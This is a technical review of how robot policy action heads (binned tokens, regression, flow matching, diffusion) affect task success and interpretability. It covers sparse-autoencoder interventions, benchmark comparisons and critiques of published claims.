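# Output parameterization and the steerability and interpretability of AI policies

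## Policies, action heads and the tools for looking inside them

A policy is a model that maps observations, and often an instruction, to actions. In robotics, the observations are usually camera images, sometimes with joint angles, and the actions are small movements of an arm and its gripper. Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitation. A person guides a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the model until its output matches what the person did in the same situation.

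A policy's output parameterization is the form its decisions take. A language model picks one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and some robot policies do the same with a vocabulary of movements. Others output real numbers, or sample a movement from a generative model like those that make images. Engineers have mostly debated this choice in terms of speed and task success. It may also matter for supervising a policy, because the output form determines what a supervisor can read or forbid at the last step. For example, an engineer can remove a token from the options before the policy chooses, but can't do this when the policy outputs a single real number.

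### From camera image to arm movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built from a pretrained model of images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical one, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Two vision encoders divide the camera image into patches and turn each patch into a vector of features. A small network, the projector, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words, so that image patches and instruction words form one sequence. The language model processes this sequence and outputs seven tokens: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. After the robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the process repeats.

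Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* that generating the seven tokens for a single time step takes 0.33 seconds on a data-center GPU, while two-armed robots may need 25 to 50 commands a second. Many policies therefore predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot usually carries out before the policy processes a new observation. Kim and colleagues used chunks of 8 steps in simulation. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, generates chunks of 50.

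The action head is the part of a policy that turns internal activations into actions. *StarVLA* (2026), which presents an open-source codebase for building VLAs, divides all VLAs into a backbone that encodes the scene and the instruction and a head that turns the result into motor commands. In OpenVLA, the head is the language model's ordinary output layer. In π0.5, it is a second transformer with 18 layers, called the action expert, which attends to the backbone's activations.

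OpenVLA uses binned action tokens, which divide the range of each coordinate into 256 intervals and give each interval a token. Frequency tokens represent a whole chunk. The FAST tokenizer treats each coordinate's path as a wave, measures its slow and fast components, and compresses them into a short token sequence. A regression head outputs the coordinate values directly in one pass, with no distribution over alternatives. Diffusion starts from a chunk of random numbers and removes noise in several steps until a movement remains. Flow matching also starts from a random chunk, but turns it into a movement by following a learned velocity field. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) generates the chunk from the observation and a latent variable, a short vector meant to capture variation in style between demonstrations.

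Research on the inner workings of policies often uses the same few models. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened on six of them and list their sizes and structure in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The π0-FAST entry is based on *FAST* (2025).

| Policy | Parameters | Output type | Network that produces the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7B | binned tokens | the language model |
| π0-FAST | 2B (backbone) | frequency tokens | the language model |
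| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | regression | small network on the language model's final activations |
| π0.5 | 3B | flow matching | separate 18-layer action expert |
| X-VLA | about 1B | flow matching | 24-layer transformer |
| SmolVLA | 450M | flow matching | 32-layer expert, interleaved with the vision-language model |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3B | diffusion / flow matching | 16-layer diffusion transformer |
| ACT | 80M | CVAE | encoder-decoder, no language input |

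### Reading and editing activations

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its sequence, whether that position holds an image patch, a word or an action. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Researchers usually inspect or change a model's activations here, because later layers build on what earlier layers added. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position in OpenVLA-OFT and 1,024 in π0.5's action expert.

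The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict some quantity, such as the height of the gripper, from the policy's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the policy acts on it. Grant and colleagues trained probes to distinguish kinds of prompt, such as correct, empty and negated ones, and got over 99% accuracy in the late layers of every policy that takes language. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% in the matched baseline.

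Determining what information a policy uses requires an intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter records activations during one run and copies them into another. If the second run behaves like the first, the copied activations carry the information that made the two runs behave differently. Activation steering changes behavior at run time without retraining, most simply by adding a vector to the residual stream: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, the average difference in activations between two sets of runs, or a dictionary of features.

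Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply such dictionaries. A single coordinate of the residual stream tends to take part in many unrelated behaviors, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites the whole activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Work on robot policies mostly uses the top-k design from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). For an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ features,

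$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_e(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\,z + b .$$

The matrix $W_e$ gives every feature a score, and $\mathrm{TopK}_k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. Because $k$ fixes the number of active features, training doesn't need the extra penalty that older SAEs used to keep $z$ sparse. Grant and colleagues set $k$ to 64 and $m$ to four or eight times $d$, so an SAE on π0.5's action expert has at least 4,096 features, of which 64 are active at each position.

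A toy case with $d=3$, $m=4$, $k=2$ and $b=0$ shows the arithmetic. Let the four feature directions be $f_1=(1,0,0)$, $f_2=(0,1,0)$, $f_3=(0,0,1)$ and $f_4=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, and let the encoder use the same directions, as Grant and colleagues' SAEs do. For $h=(2.0,\,1.3,\,1.6)$ the scores are 2.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. Only $f_1$ and $f_4$ survive, so $z=(2.0,\,0,\,0,\,2.06)$ and

$$\hat{h} = 2.0\,f_1 + 2.06\,f_4 = (2.0,\;1.236,\;1.648),$$

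which misses $h$ by a vector of length 0.08. Suppose $f_4$ turned out to be active whenever the gripper closes. An experimenter could set its 2.06 to zero, or double it, and watch what the robot does. Doubling $f_2$ would do nothing, because its coefficient is already zero; bringing in an inactive feature means adding its direction outright. The experimenter must also decide whether to substitute the edited reconstruction for $h$ or to add only the edit to $h$, which leaves the 0.08 error out of the policy.

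The dictionary's features come without labels. To find the features for a concept, Grant and colleagues compared episodes with and without it, took the standardized difference in each feature's activation, and multiplied that by how often the feature ranked in the top 64. The resulting score shows only correlation, so they accept a feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it has the matching effect on the robot.

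### Three tests of control

A readable dictionary is of limited use to someone standing next to a robot arm. What an operator would want to know comes down to three tests:

- Does an internal edit change behavior as intended?
- Can a monitor tell when the policy is failing?
- Can the operator guarantee that the policy respects a constraint?

An edit can easily break a policy, so most of the difficulty is in producing the intended change. Grant and colleagues overwrote activations in two layers of π0.5's action expert with random vectors of the same length as real activations. Success fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another, and the resulting movements had almost no similarity to either the prompted task or the comparison task. A convincing edit therefore has to produce a change that the experimenter named beforehand, and do so more often than a random edit of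 equal size.

Monitoring requires a record of what went wrong, and the robot's own signals can be a poor one. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp, and that a missed grasp may come from a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grip or late execution. The signals available to a monitor also depend on the output type. A token head assigns a probability to every option, while a regression head gives one answer with no measure of uncertainty. With a diffusion or flow head, the monitor can draw several samples and measure how much they disagree. Whether any of these signals rises before a failure has to be tested.

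A policy that makes 500 attempts without a violation could still have a violation rate of about one in 170, at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing no violations requires a mechanism that makes them impossible. If the policy outputs tokens, constrained decoding does this by removing the forbidden options before the policy chooses. A policy that outputs real numbers needs a separate layer to correct or reject the proposed action. Either way, the guarantee covers only the command that reaches the robot. Whether the arm avoids a glass on the table also depends on the controller, the contact forces and anything the camera missed.

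### Why experimenters run the robot

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task in which the policy's actions affect what it sees next. Because of this feedback, a fixed set of recorded images and correct actions is a weak test of a robot policy. If the gripper closes a centimeter too far left and pushes the cup, the next image shows a scene that no demonstration contained, and the next action is likely to be worse. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard remedy to DAgger, a method in which experts label the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead it into.

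Offline scores can fail to show how well a policy will perform its task. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relation between a policy's error on held-out recordings and its success at the task. When Grant and colleagues averaged activations over π0.5's 50 action positions before encoding them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the SAE explained over 95% of the variance, but running the policy on the SAE's output cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%.

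Rollout results are noisy, though. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 rollouts, and retraining the same design from different random seeds changed the results by a similar amount. With 50 rollouts the standard error can reach 7 points, so experiments of that size can establish only large effects.

Many rollouts in this field take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions to handle household objects. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. VLA studies usually report results on four suites of ten tasks: Spatial varies where objects are, Object varies which object to pick up, Goal varies what to do in the same scene, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) has tasks with several steps. An episode counts as a success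 if the simulated scene meets set conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate. A common protocol runs 50 episodes per task, or 500 per suite.

High scores on LIBERO are weak evidence of robustness. Policies that succeed over 90% of the time can fail when someone moves an object a few centimeters. LIBERO-Plus, an extension with 10,030 test tasks, measures robustness by varying seven factors, including camera angle, lighting and object layout.

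### What a comparison of two models can show

Comparing a published token policy with a continuous one can overstate the effect of output type, because the two may also differ in other ways. OpenVLA scores 76.5% on LIBERO and its continuous successor, OpenVLA-OFT, scores 97.1%, but only about 5 of those 20 points come from the change in output type. In Kim and colleagues' breakdown, predicting 8-step chunks in one parallel pass, still with binned tokens, raised success to 90.2%. Switching to continuous numbers raised it to 95.3%, and extra inputs, including a wrist camera, accounted for the rest.

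π0 and π0-FAST differ in more than their outputs too. According to *FAST*, the flow version generates a chunk in 10 steps through a 300-million-parameter action expert, while the token version takes 30 to 60 steps through the full 2-billion-parameter backbone. Their published LIBERO scores are 94.1% and 85.5%. *StarVLA* attached comparable heads to one shared backbone and trained them on the same data, and the gap nearly vanished: 95.7% for flow matching and 95.4% for frequency tokens, with its other two heads at 96.5% and 96.6%.

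The head still matters. Sun and colleagues also held the backbone and training data fixed but tested on LIBERO-Plus, where frequency tokens reached 57.7% and every other head reached at least 72.7%. A detail unrelated to output type could also reverse a ranking. Flow matching beat regression by 2.6 points when both heads started from random weights, but lost by 4.4 points when both started as copies of the language model's last layers. The flow head's internal blocks also changed between those conditions.

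Experiments on a policy's internals have all of these confounds and one more, the point of intervention. Grant and colleagues could overwrite the full residual stream in most of their models, but SmolVLA's code limited them to changing what one sublayer adds to it, which is a milder operation. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are the closest natural pair for isolating the effect of output type because they share vision encoders and a language model. But besides switching the output from tokens to numbers, OpenVLA-OFT added chunking, parallel decoding and an attention pattern that lets every action position attend to all the others.

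## Four action heads compared on the same robots

Yi and colleagues avoided most of the confounds of comparing published models by training four heads on one backbone design with the same data. The heads differ in whether they output real numbers or tokens, and in whether they produce the action chunk in one pass or refine it over several. The paper calls the four combinations continuous regression, continuous flow, discrete regression and discrete flow. Discrete regression is classification, since the head picks one bin for each coordinate, but the name marks it as the one-pass counterpart of continuous regression.

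The four-head comparison was designed to challenge the belief that robots need real-valued outputs because bins are too coarse for fine movements. Kim and colleagues cited this coarseness as a reason to try continuous outputs, which beat 256-bin tokens by about 5 points on LIBERO. However, their token head was a single linear layer and their continuous head was a new multilayer network, so their test changed the head's architecture as well as the output type.

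### From observation to action chunk

Each head receives an observation $o$ and outputs a chunk $a$ of $H$ time steps with $M$ coordinates each. In the VLA experiments $H=24$ and $M=7$, so a chunk has 168 values. Positions in the chunk are relative to where the gripper was when the policy made its prediction.

Continuous regression outputs the action chunk directly, $\hat a=\pi(o)$, and training minimizes the squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(o)-a\|^2$. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the chunks that demonstrators produced for observation $o$, $\mathbb{E}[a\mid o]$.

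Continuous flow starts from a chunk of random noise, $\epsilon$. In the simplest version, the head sees a blend of noise and a demonstrated chunk during training, $x_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,a$, and learns the velocity that leads from one to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t,o)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2 .$$

To produce an action, the head draws fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in $N$ steps, $x_{t+1/N}=x_t+\tfrac{1}{N}\,v(x_t,t,o)$, so different noise can lead to different movements.

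The discrete heads need a quantizer, which converts coordinates to bins and back. If a coordinate runs from $\ell$ to $u$ and has $B$ bins of width $\Delta=(u-\ell)/B$, then

$$z=\mathrm{clip}_{[1,B]}\!\left(1+\left\lfloor\frac{a-\ell}{\Delta}\right\rfloor\right),\qquad \hat a=\ell+\left(z-\tfrac12\right)\Delta .$$

The first formula gives the bin number and the second returns the center of that bin. With eight bins between −1 and 1, a value of 0.30 falls in bin 6 and is decoded as 0.375. Yi and colleagues used 512 bins, so the rounding error for any value inside the range is at most about 0.1% of that range.

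Discrete regression gives each of the $L=HM$ positions a probability for every bin and picks the most likely one. Its distribution over whole chunks is a product:

$$p(z\mid o)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j(z_j\mid o).$$

Training uses cross-entropy, which rewards placing high probability on the demonstrated bin. On RoboCasa, the training target also gave nearby bins some weight, with a direct neighbor getting about 4.5% as much as the correct bin.

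Discrete flow also predicts probabilities position by position, but it runs repeatedly and sees its own current draft. Training corrupts a demonstrated chunk: each token keeps its true value with probability $\alpha(t)$ and otherwise takes a random bin. From the corrupted chunk $z_t$, the head learns to recover the original tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DF}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\tfrac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p_j(z_j\mid z_t,t,o)\Big].$$

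Generation starts from random tokens. At step $n$ the head proposes a new token for every position, and each position takes up its proposal with probability

$$\eta_n=\frac{\alpha(t_{n+1})-\alpha(t_n)}{1-\alpha(t_n)} .$$

Since $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the last step replaces every token. Within a step, the head still chooses tokens independently, but each choice depends on the whole draft from the previous step, so later steps can fix conflicts between tokens.

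### One obstacle, two ways around it

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the weakness of averaging with an obstacle that demonstrators pass on either side. The average of the two routes hits the obstacle. A numerical version of this example shows that choosing tokens independently can also fail, but differently.

Consider only the robot's sideways position at two moments, shortly before the obstacle and alongside it. Suppose the demonstrations look like this:

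| Share of demonstrations | Before the obstacle | Alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 cm left | 5 cm left |
| 30% | 5 cm right | 5 cm right |
| 30% | center | 5 cm right |

Continuous regression predicts the average movements, 0.5 cm left and then 1 cm right, and hits the obstacle. Discrete regression can fail even if it learns every probability correctly. It first goes left, the most likely choice at 40%, and then right, the most likely choice at 60%. This takes it across the front of the obstacle, a path nobody demonstrated.

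Yi and colleagues call this factorization error, which arises because a product of separate probabilities doesn't record which choices belong together. Gao and colleagues point out that one-pass decoding in OpenVLA-OFT has the same limitation. Some of the binned tokens' 5-point deficit on LIBERO may therefore have come from conflicting tokens rather than from rounding.

Both flow heads can avoid this problem. In continuous flow, the starting noise can determine the route, with some draws leading left and others right. In discrete flow, once the draft contains "left" at the first moment, the prediction for the second can depend on it.

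### Guidance

Classifier-free guidance offers a cheaper remedy. In 10% of training examples, Yi and colleagues replaced the encoded observation with a learned placeholder, $\varnothing$, so that the same head also learned which actions are common regardless of the scene. At run time the two predictions combine as

$$p_j^{\text{CFG}}(k\mid o)\;\propto\;p_j(k\mid o)^{1+\lambda}\;p_j(k\mid\varnothing)^{-\lambda},$$

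where $k$ is a bin and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The formula favors bins that the observation makes more likely than they would otherwise be. Continuous flow applies the same idea to its velocity, $(1+\lambda)\,v(x_t,t,o)-\lambda\,v(x_t,t,\varnothing)$. Continuous regression has only one chunk to offer, and guidance would merely push that chunk further from the dataset average, so they left it unguided. The cost is a second pass through the action head at each step, with no extra pass through the backbone. Guidance can also steer a policy toward different behavior, but here its purpose was to improve performance on the assigned task.

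Discrete regression takes the top bin at each position, so guidance can help it only by changing which bin is on top. Suppose that at the second moment the head gives left 40% and right 60% when it sees the obstacle, and 20% and 50% when it doesn't. With $\lambda=2$, left scores $0.4^3/0.2^2=1.6$ and right scores $0.6^3/0.5^2=0.86$, so the head picks left. If left also stays on top at the first moment, the robot passes cleanly. But because the formula treats each position separately, with other numbers it could create a conflict instead of removing one.

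### Results on RoboCasa

The largest comparison used RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of kitchen tasks. Each head had about 370 million parameters and was attached to a 3-billion-parameter vision-language backbone of the same design, initialized from π0's weights. Yi and colleagues trained each version for 150,000 steps on the same mixture of RoboCasa data, LIBERO-Plus demonstrations and DROID, a collection of 76,000 recordings from real robots. They then ran 500 episodes for each of five seeds, covering single-step tasks, multistep tasks from the training data and new combinations of familiar steps.

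The table shows success rates for each head at its best decoding settings. The main setup uses relative positions. Absolute positions are coordinates in the robot's own frame. With a frozen backbone, only the head and a small connecting network were trained.

| Head | Main setup | Absolute positions | Backbone from π0.5 | Frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous regression | 38.8% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 10.2% |
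| Continuous flow | 52.7% | 39.0% | 58.2% | 13.4% |
| Discrete regression | 49.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% | 10.2% |
| Discrete flow | 53.9% | 47.0% | 60.2% | 11.2% |

In the main setup, the two flow heads are too close to rank because they differ by only 1.2 points, and continuous flow had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across seeds. Continuous regression is clearly behind. The choice of coordinates mattered much more for the continuous heads than for the discrete ones. When the targets became absolute, the continuous heads lost 14 and 21 points, while discrete regression lost 2 and discrete flow lost 7.

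Guidance raised discrete regression's success rate from 27.1% to 49.2% of episodes. Most of the gain came from multistep tasks. In a separate sweep with a single checkpoint, success rose from about 10% to 34.8% on familiar multistep tasks and from about 12% to 39.4% on new combinations. Guidance added only about one percentage point to each flow head, and a strong setting of $\lambda=4$ lowered continuous flow to 43.1%. Guidance also needed enough refinement steps. With $\lambda=2$ and only two steps, continuous flow succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% without guidance.

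Yi and colleagues ran smaller comparisons on two LIBERO suites, four tasks from RoboMimic (a simulated manipulation benchmark that includes precise insertion and two-armed handover), and real robots that threw bottles into bins, opened pen caps and turned mugs upright. They again report that discrete flow does as well as or slightly better than continuous flow, and that discrete regression beats continuous regression.

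### Does discrete regression always win?

According to the paper, discrete regression "always" has higher task success than continuous regression. The unguided RoboCasa result contradicts this, with discrete regression at 27.1% and continuous regression at 38.8%. The claim holds only when discrete regression runs in a favorable configuration.

Guidance is one such configuration, and quantile bins are another. Uniform bins have equal width, while quantile bins each hold the same number of training values. With quantile bins, discrete regression reached 49.8% without guidance and 49.0% with it. So tokens can beat real numbers in a single unguided pass, though not with uniform bins. Yi and colleagues say they have no concrete explanation for why quantile bins help this head so much. Even the best configuration doesn't always win, since the two regression heads tied at 10.2% with a frozen backbone.

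The RoboMimic results are weaker evidence than those from RoboCasa, where the networks match closely. Each head's reported score is its best across tokenizers, flow variants and guidance weights. Each evaluation had 32 episodes, which gives a standard error of up to 9 points for a single run. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors heads with more settings to try, and continuous regression had the fewest. The continuous heads also used a different network, with eight encoder and eight decoder blocks and one action token per time step, while the discrete heads had twelve blocks and one token per coordinate.

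### What held the one-pass heads back

The position errors suggest that rounding was not the main problem for discrete regression. Its average error was lower than continuous regression's on held-out LIBERO-Plus recordings (2.5 mm against 9.9 mm) and higher on DROID (25.1 mm against 21.6 mm). Fixing a rounding problem should also have made the predicted positions clearly more accurate, but guidance reduced the average error only from about 18.1 to 17.5 mm while raising RoboCasa success by 22 points.

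The most direct evidence for factorization error comes from a fifth head that predicts the 24 time steps in order, each conditioned on the ones before. It still outputs tokens and predicts the coordinates within a time step independently. Without guidance, it succeeded in 42.8% of episodes, almost 16 percentage points more than discrete regression. Conditioning each time step on earlier ones therefore recovered much of the lost performance.

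Yi and colleagues also tried to measure the conflicts by counting ambiguous tokens, which are position tokens whose probabilities have two well-separated peaks. Discrete regression averaged 3.0 per chunk, and discrete flow with ten steps averaged 0.6. However, the count predicts success poorly. Discrete flow with two steps had 4.9 ambiguous tokens, more than discrete regression, but still succeeded 47.0% of the time. Going from five to twenty steps lowered the count from 1.5 to 0.2 but barely changed the success rate. Factorization error remains a good explanation for the weakness of unguided discrete regression, but the count doesn't measure how much harm the error does.

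Continuous regression has the opposite fault: its movements are too smooth. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. For the gripper position $a_h$ at step $h$, the paper approximates it by

$$\Delta^3 a_h=a_{h+3}-3a_{h+2}+3a_{h+1}-a_h ,$$

averages its length over the chunk, and divides the result for the predicted chunk by the result for the demonstrated one. A jerk ratio of 1 means that the prediction varies as much as the demonstration. Across eight data sources, the median ratio was between 0.04 and 0.29 for continuous regression and between 0.29 and 1.31 for discrete regression. The two flow heads fell between about 0.2 and 0.6.

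Yi and colleagues present this greater variation as a reason discrete heads succeed, but their own results limit that argument. They measured the jerk ratio without guidance, the same condition in which discrete regression did worse than continuous regression on RoboCasa. A head that jumps between two routes also produces a lot of jerk, so a ratio near 1 can reflect either well-timed movements or spurious ones.

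A related test measured how much predictions change as the scene changes. Between observations four steps apart in a recording, the chunk from discrete regression changed 94% as much as the demonstrator's, compared with 70% for discrete flow, 63% for continuous flow and 58% for continuous regression. But discrete regression also reacted strongly to small disturbances. After a slight push in simulation, its predictions shifted by about twice their normal random variation, while those of discrete flow shifted by 19% of theirs and those of continuous flow by 6%. Part of this difference arises because discrete regression's predictions vary so little to begin with. In absolute terms, they shifted only about 30% more than those of discrete flow.

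### Do the tokens need to encode distance?

An ordinary classifier treats bin 200 as equally different from bins 201 and 500. This does not appear to be a handicap, since Yi and colleagues tested several kinds of tokens that encode distance or compress whole movements, and none beat the best discrete flow result of 53.9%. A learned tokenizer called nFSQ reached 52.4%, FAST tokens reached 46.2%, and residual vector quantization, which encodes a movement as successive corrections, reached 38.2%. Corrupting tokens toward nearby bins instead of random ones during training gave 52.8%, but a second version with a different distance measure and schedule gave only 4.6%.

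For discrete regression, the tokenizer mattered more. Quantile bins helped, while residual vector quantization cut success to 14.4%. FAST failed because the one-pass head never produced a token sequence that the decoder could turn into a movement. Plain bins avoid this problem because every token sequence decodes to a valid movement.

Built-in distance adds little, possibly because the heads learn it anyway. In policies trained on a real two-armed robot, the researchers compared output embeddings, the vectors that determine each bin's score. Neighboring bins had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 in discrete regression and 0.40 in discrete flow, and similarity fell to chance level for bins about 45 apart. The most similar other bin was a direct neighbor for 88% of bins in discrete regression and for all bins in discrete flow. Smoothed training labels could produce some of this order in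 discrete regression, because they reward probability on nearby bins. But discrete flow was trained with plain cross-entropy and showed the order even more clearly.

This local order also makes the output layer easier to interpret, because nearby vectors represent similar movements. But the first two principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which they vary most, explain only about 10% of the variance, so the order isn't a single axis from small to large.

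### Regression against flow

On RoboCasa, continuous flow beat continuous regression by 14 points. The obstacle example suggests that this is because regression averages routes that should stay separate. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation and found little support for it. The study turned flow networks into regression policies by fixing the noise and time inputs at zero, which kept the architecture identical. Across 28 benchmarks, regression came within 5% of flow on most tasks when both used their best architecture. The clearest exceptions were tasks that required high precision, such as Tool Hang, in which the robot has to insert a part exactly and then hang a tool on it.

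When π0 was fine-tuned on LIBERO with each objective, regression with squared error averaged 90.6% success over the four suites and flow averaged 92.5%. Flow led by 4.8 points on the Object suite and 3.6 on the multistep suite (81.6% against 78.0%), while regression led by 1.4 on Spatial.

If flow succeeded by keeping several routes apart, averaging its samples should make it fail. Pan and colleagues averaged the actions from 64 noise samples and executed the average. Success fell from 80% with ordinary sampling to 76% on Tool Hang, and from 97% to 95% on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. They also sampled actions from positions where going left or right around the block would work equally well, and every sample went to the same side. They attribute this to sparse demonstrations, in which two people rarely do different things in nearly the same situation, so a policy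 can switch routes as the observation changes without ever representing both at once.

A further test is less decisive than the researchers suggest. They replaced the human demonstrations for Tool Hang with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in a given situation. Flow still beat regression, 72% to 64%, but its lead shrank from 20 points to 8. Variety in the human demonstrations may have caused part of the original gap, although the new dataset could also differ in other ways.

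What did help was refining the action in more than one pass. Pan and colleagues built a two-step policy that involves no sampling at run time:

$$\hat a_0=\pi(o,\,0,\,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi(o,\,0.9\,\hat a_0,\,0.9).$$

The last input indicates which step the network is on. During training, the second step receives a demonstrated action mixed with a little noise, $0.9\,a+0.1\,\epsilon$, and learns to recover the original. This policy reached 80% on Tool Hang. Removing either the second step or the training noise lowered that to 54%. On LIBERO, the two-step policy averaged 92.7%, about the same as flow. Repeated correction can therefore provide the benefit of a flow head without a distribution over actions.

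*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot needs several options mainly at junctions and can act deterministically in between. In the paper's two-dimensional navigation task with four valid routes, flow matching found all four. A policy that started from the robot's recent actions instead of random noise tended to produce only one route, and sometimes averaged routes and hit an obstacle. The paper concludes that flow matching gets its variety from the random start, because the learned velocity is an average.

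The RoboCasa gap is much larger than Pan and colleagues' results would suggest. One possible reason is that a mixture of many tasks and data sources may contain more conflicting demonstrations than a single task does, and Pan and colleagues left the multitask case open. The training loss may also contribute. Yi and colleagues trained continuous regression only with squared error, while OpenVLA-OFT uses absolute error, which trains the policy to predict the median instead of the mean. In Pan and colleagues' tests, absolute error raised one regression policy's success on Tool Hang from 50% to 76% but lowered success on LIBERO's multistep suite from 78.0% to 62.4%. These results don't show how a regression head trained with absolute error would have done on RoboCasa.

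### Choosing a head for reasons other than success

Precision should matter little when choosing a head, at least for tasks like these. When Yi and colleagues fitted simple mathematical functions, continuous regression had about 250 times less error than discrete regression on a smooth curve, but 3.2 times as much on a curve with sudden jumps. Robot actions include both kinds of change, since an arm moves smoothly but a gripper opens or closes. On the manipulation tasks, 512 bins were fine enough for discrete flow to match continuous flow, so engineers can choose a head because they can read or constrain its output.

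None of these experiments tested steerability, because none changed a policy's activations or asked for a behavior other than the assigned task. Two heads with equal success could respond very differently to an intervention. If an engineer forbade one bin at one position in a chunk, discrete regression would switch to the next most likely bin there and leave the other 167 tokens unchanged, which could create a new conflict. Discrete flow could adapt the other tokens if the ban applied from the first refinement step. This difference follows from how the heads work and can't be inferred from the success rates of 49.2% and 53.9%.

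Push-T shows the same gap between success and control in a policy with continuous output. The flow policy completed the task 97% of the time, but from the symmetric position every sample went around the block on the same side. Drawing more samples would not have helped an operator who needed the policy to go around the other side.

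## Putting sparse autoencoders inside policies with binned and with continuous actions

Grant and colleagues changed policies' activations and concluded that output type matters a great deal. When they inserted SAEs into two related policies, the one with binned tokens stopped working, while the one with continuous outputs kept its performance. They wrote in the abstract of an early version of their study that action tokenization "fundamentally constrains interpretability".

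The token policy was OpenVLA, which picks seven tokens in sequence, each from 256 bins. The SAEs reconstructed its activations well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.87 and 0.96. But when Grant and colleagues ran OpenVLA with an SAE in one of its layers, it completed no tasks unless that layer was the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs real numbers, succeeded 99.2% of the time. Both policies have 7 billion parameters, so the researchers ruled out model size and attributed the difference to the action representation.

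For this comparison, the paper doesn't list the task suite or the number of episodes for either policy, or OpenVLA's success rate with the SAE in the last layer. The 99.2% equals the unmodified OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite, so it may come from one favorable setting. In a later table, which covers 3,200 episodes, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with an SAE is 80.1%, averaged over 32 layers and four suites, compared with 95.4% without one. The continuous policy therefore lost about 15 points, which is a real drop but far smaller than a fall to zero.

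### Replacing an activation or adding to it

An experimenter who changes an SAE's features from $z$ to $z'$ can return the result to the policy in two ways. Replacement discards the original activation, $h$:

$$h'=W_d\,z'+b .$$

Residual write-back keeps it and adds only the change that the edit makes:

$$h'=h+W_d\,(z'-z).$$

In the earlier toy case, the SAE used features $f_1$ and $f_4$ to approximate $h=(2.0,\,1.3,\,1.6)$ as $(2.0,\,1.236,\,1.648)$. Switching off $f_4$ gives $(2.0,\,0,\,0)$ under replacement and $(2.0,\,0.064,\,-0.048)$ under residual write-back, because only residual write-back keeps the small part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

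The choice between replacement and residual write-back matters most when the experimenter edits no features. Replacement then feeds the SAE's reconstruction error into the policy at every step. Residual write-back gives $h'=h$, so the policy behaves exactly as before, however poor the SAE is. Grant and colleagues blame reconstruction error for OpenVLA's failure, so they must have used replacement in that case. Their protocol uses residual write-back when switching off individual features.

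The claim that discrete tokens prevent SAE intervention is therefore too broad. An experimenter can attach an SAE to any layer of OpenVLA without harming the policy, but must then test whether edits do anything useful. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction is still an informative test, because it shows whether the features contain everything the policy needs. If they don't, anyone interpreting the policy through those features misses part of its computation.

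### Could slips between bins cause total failure?

Grant and colleagues attribute the collapse to how OpenVLA chooses tokens. The policy takes the bin with the highest score, and a small reconstruction error can change which bin that is. Each token is also an input for predicting the next, so one wrong token can affect the rest of the action.

Slips to a neighboring bin are too small to explain a success rate of zero. If a coordinate runs from −1 to 1, each of the 256 bins is $2/256\approx0.0078$ wide, so a slip to the next bin changes the command by that amount. If each of an action's seven tokens slips 5% of the time, about 30% of actions contain at least one slip ($1-0.95^7\approx0.30$). But over 200 steps, any one coordinate slips only about ten times. Even if all ten slips go in the same direction, they add up to 0.078, less than a tenth of a single full-strength command. The policy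 also sees a new image after every step and can correct the drift.

Taking the top bin can remove errors. If the best bin's score is 0.4 above the next best and the reconstruction error changes each score by at most 0.1, the policy outputs the same token. A regression head has no such threshold, so small errors generally change the action sent to the robot. Whether binning helps or hurts depends on how large the lead usually is compared with the error, which the paper doesn't report.

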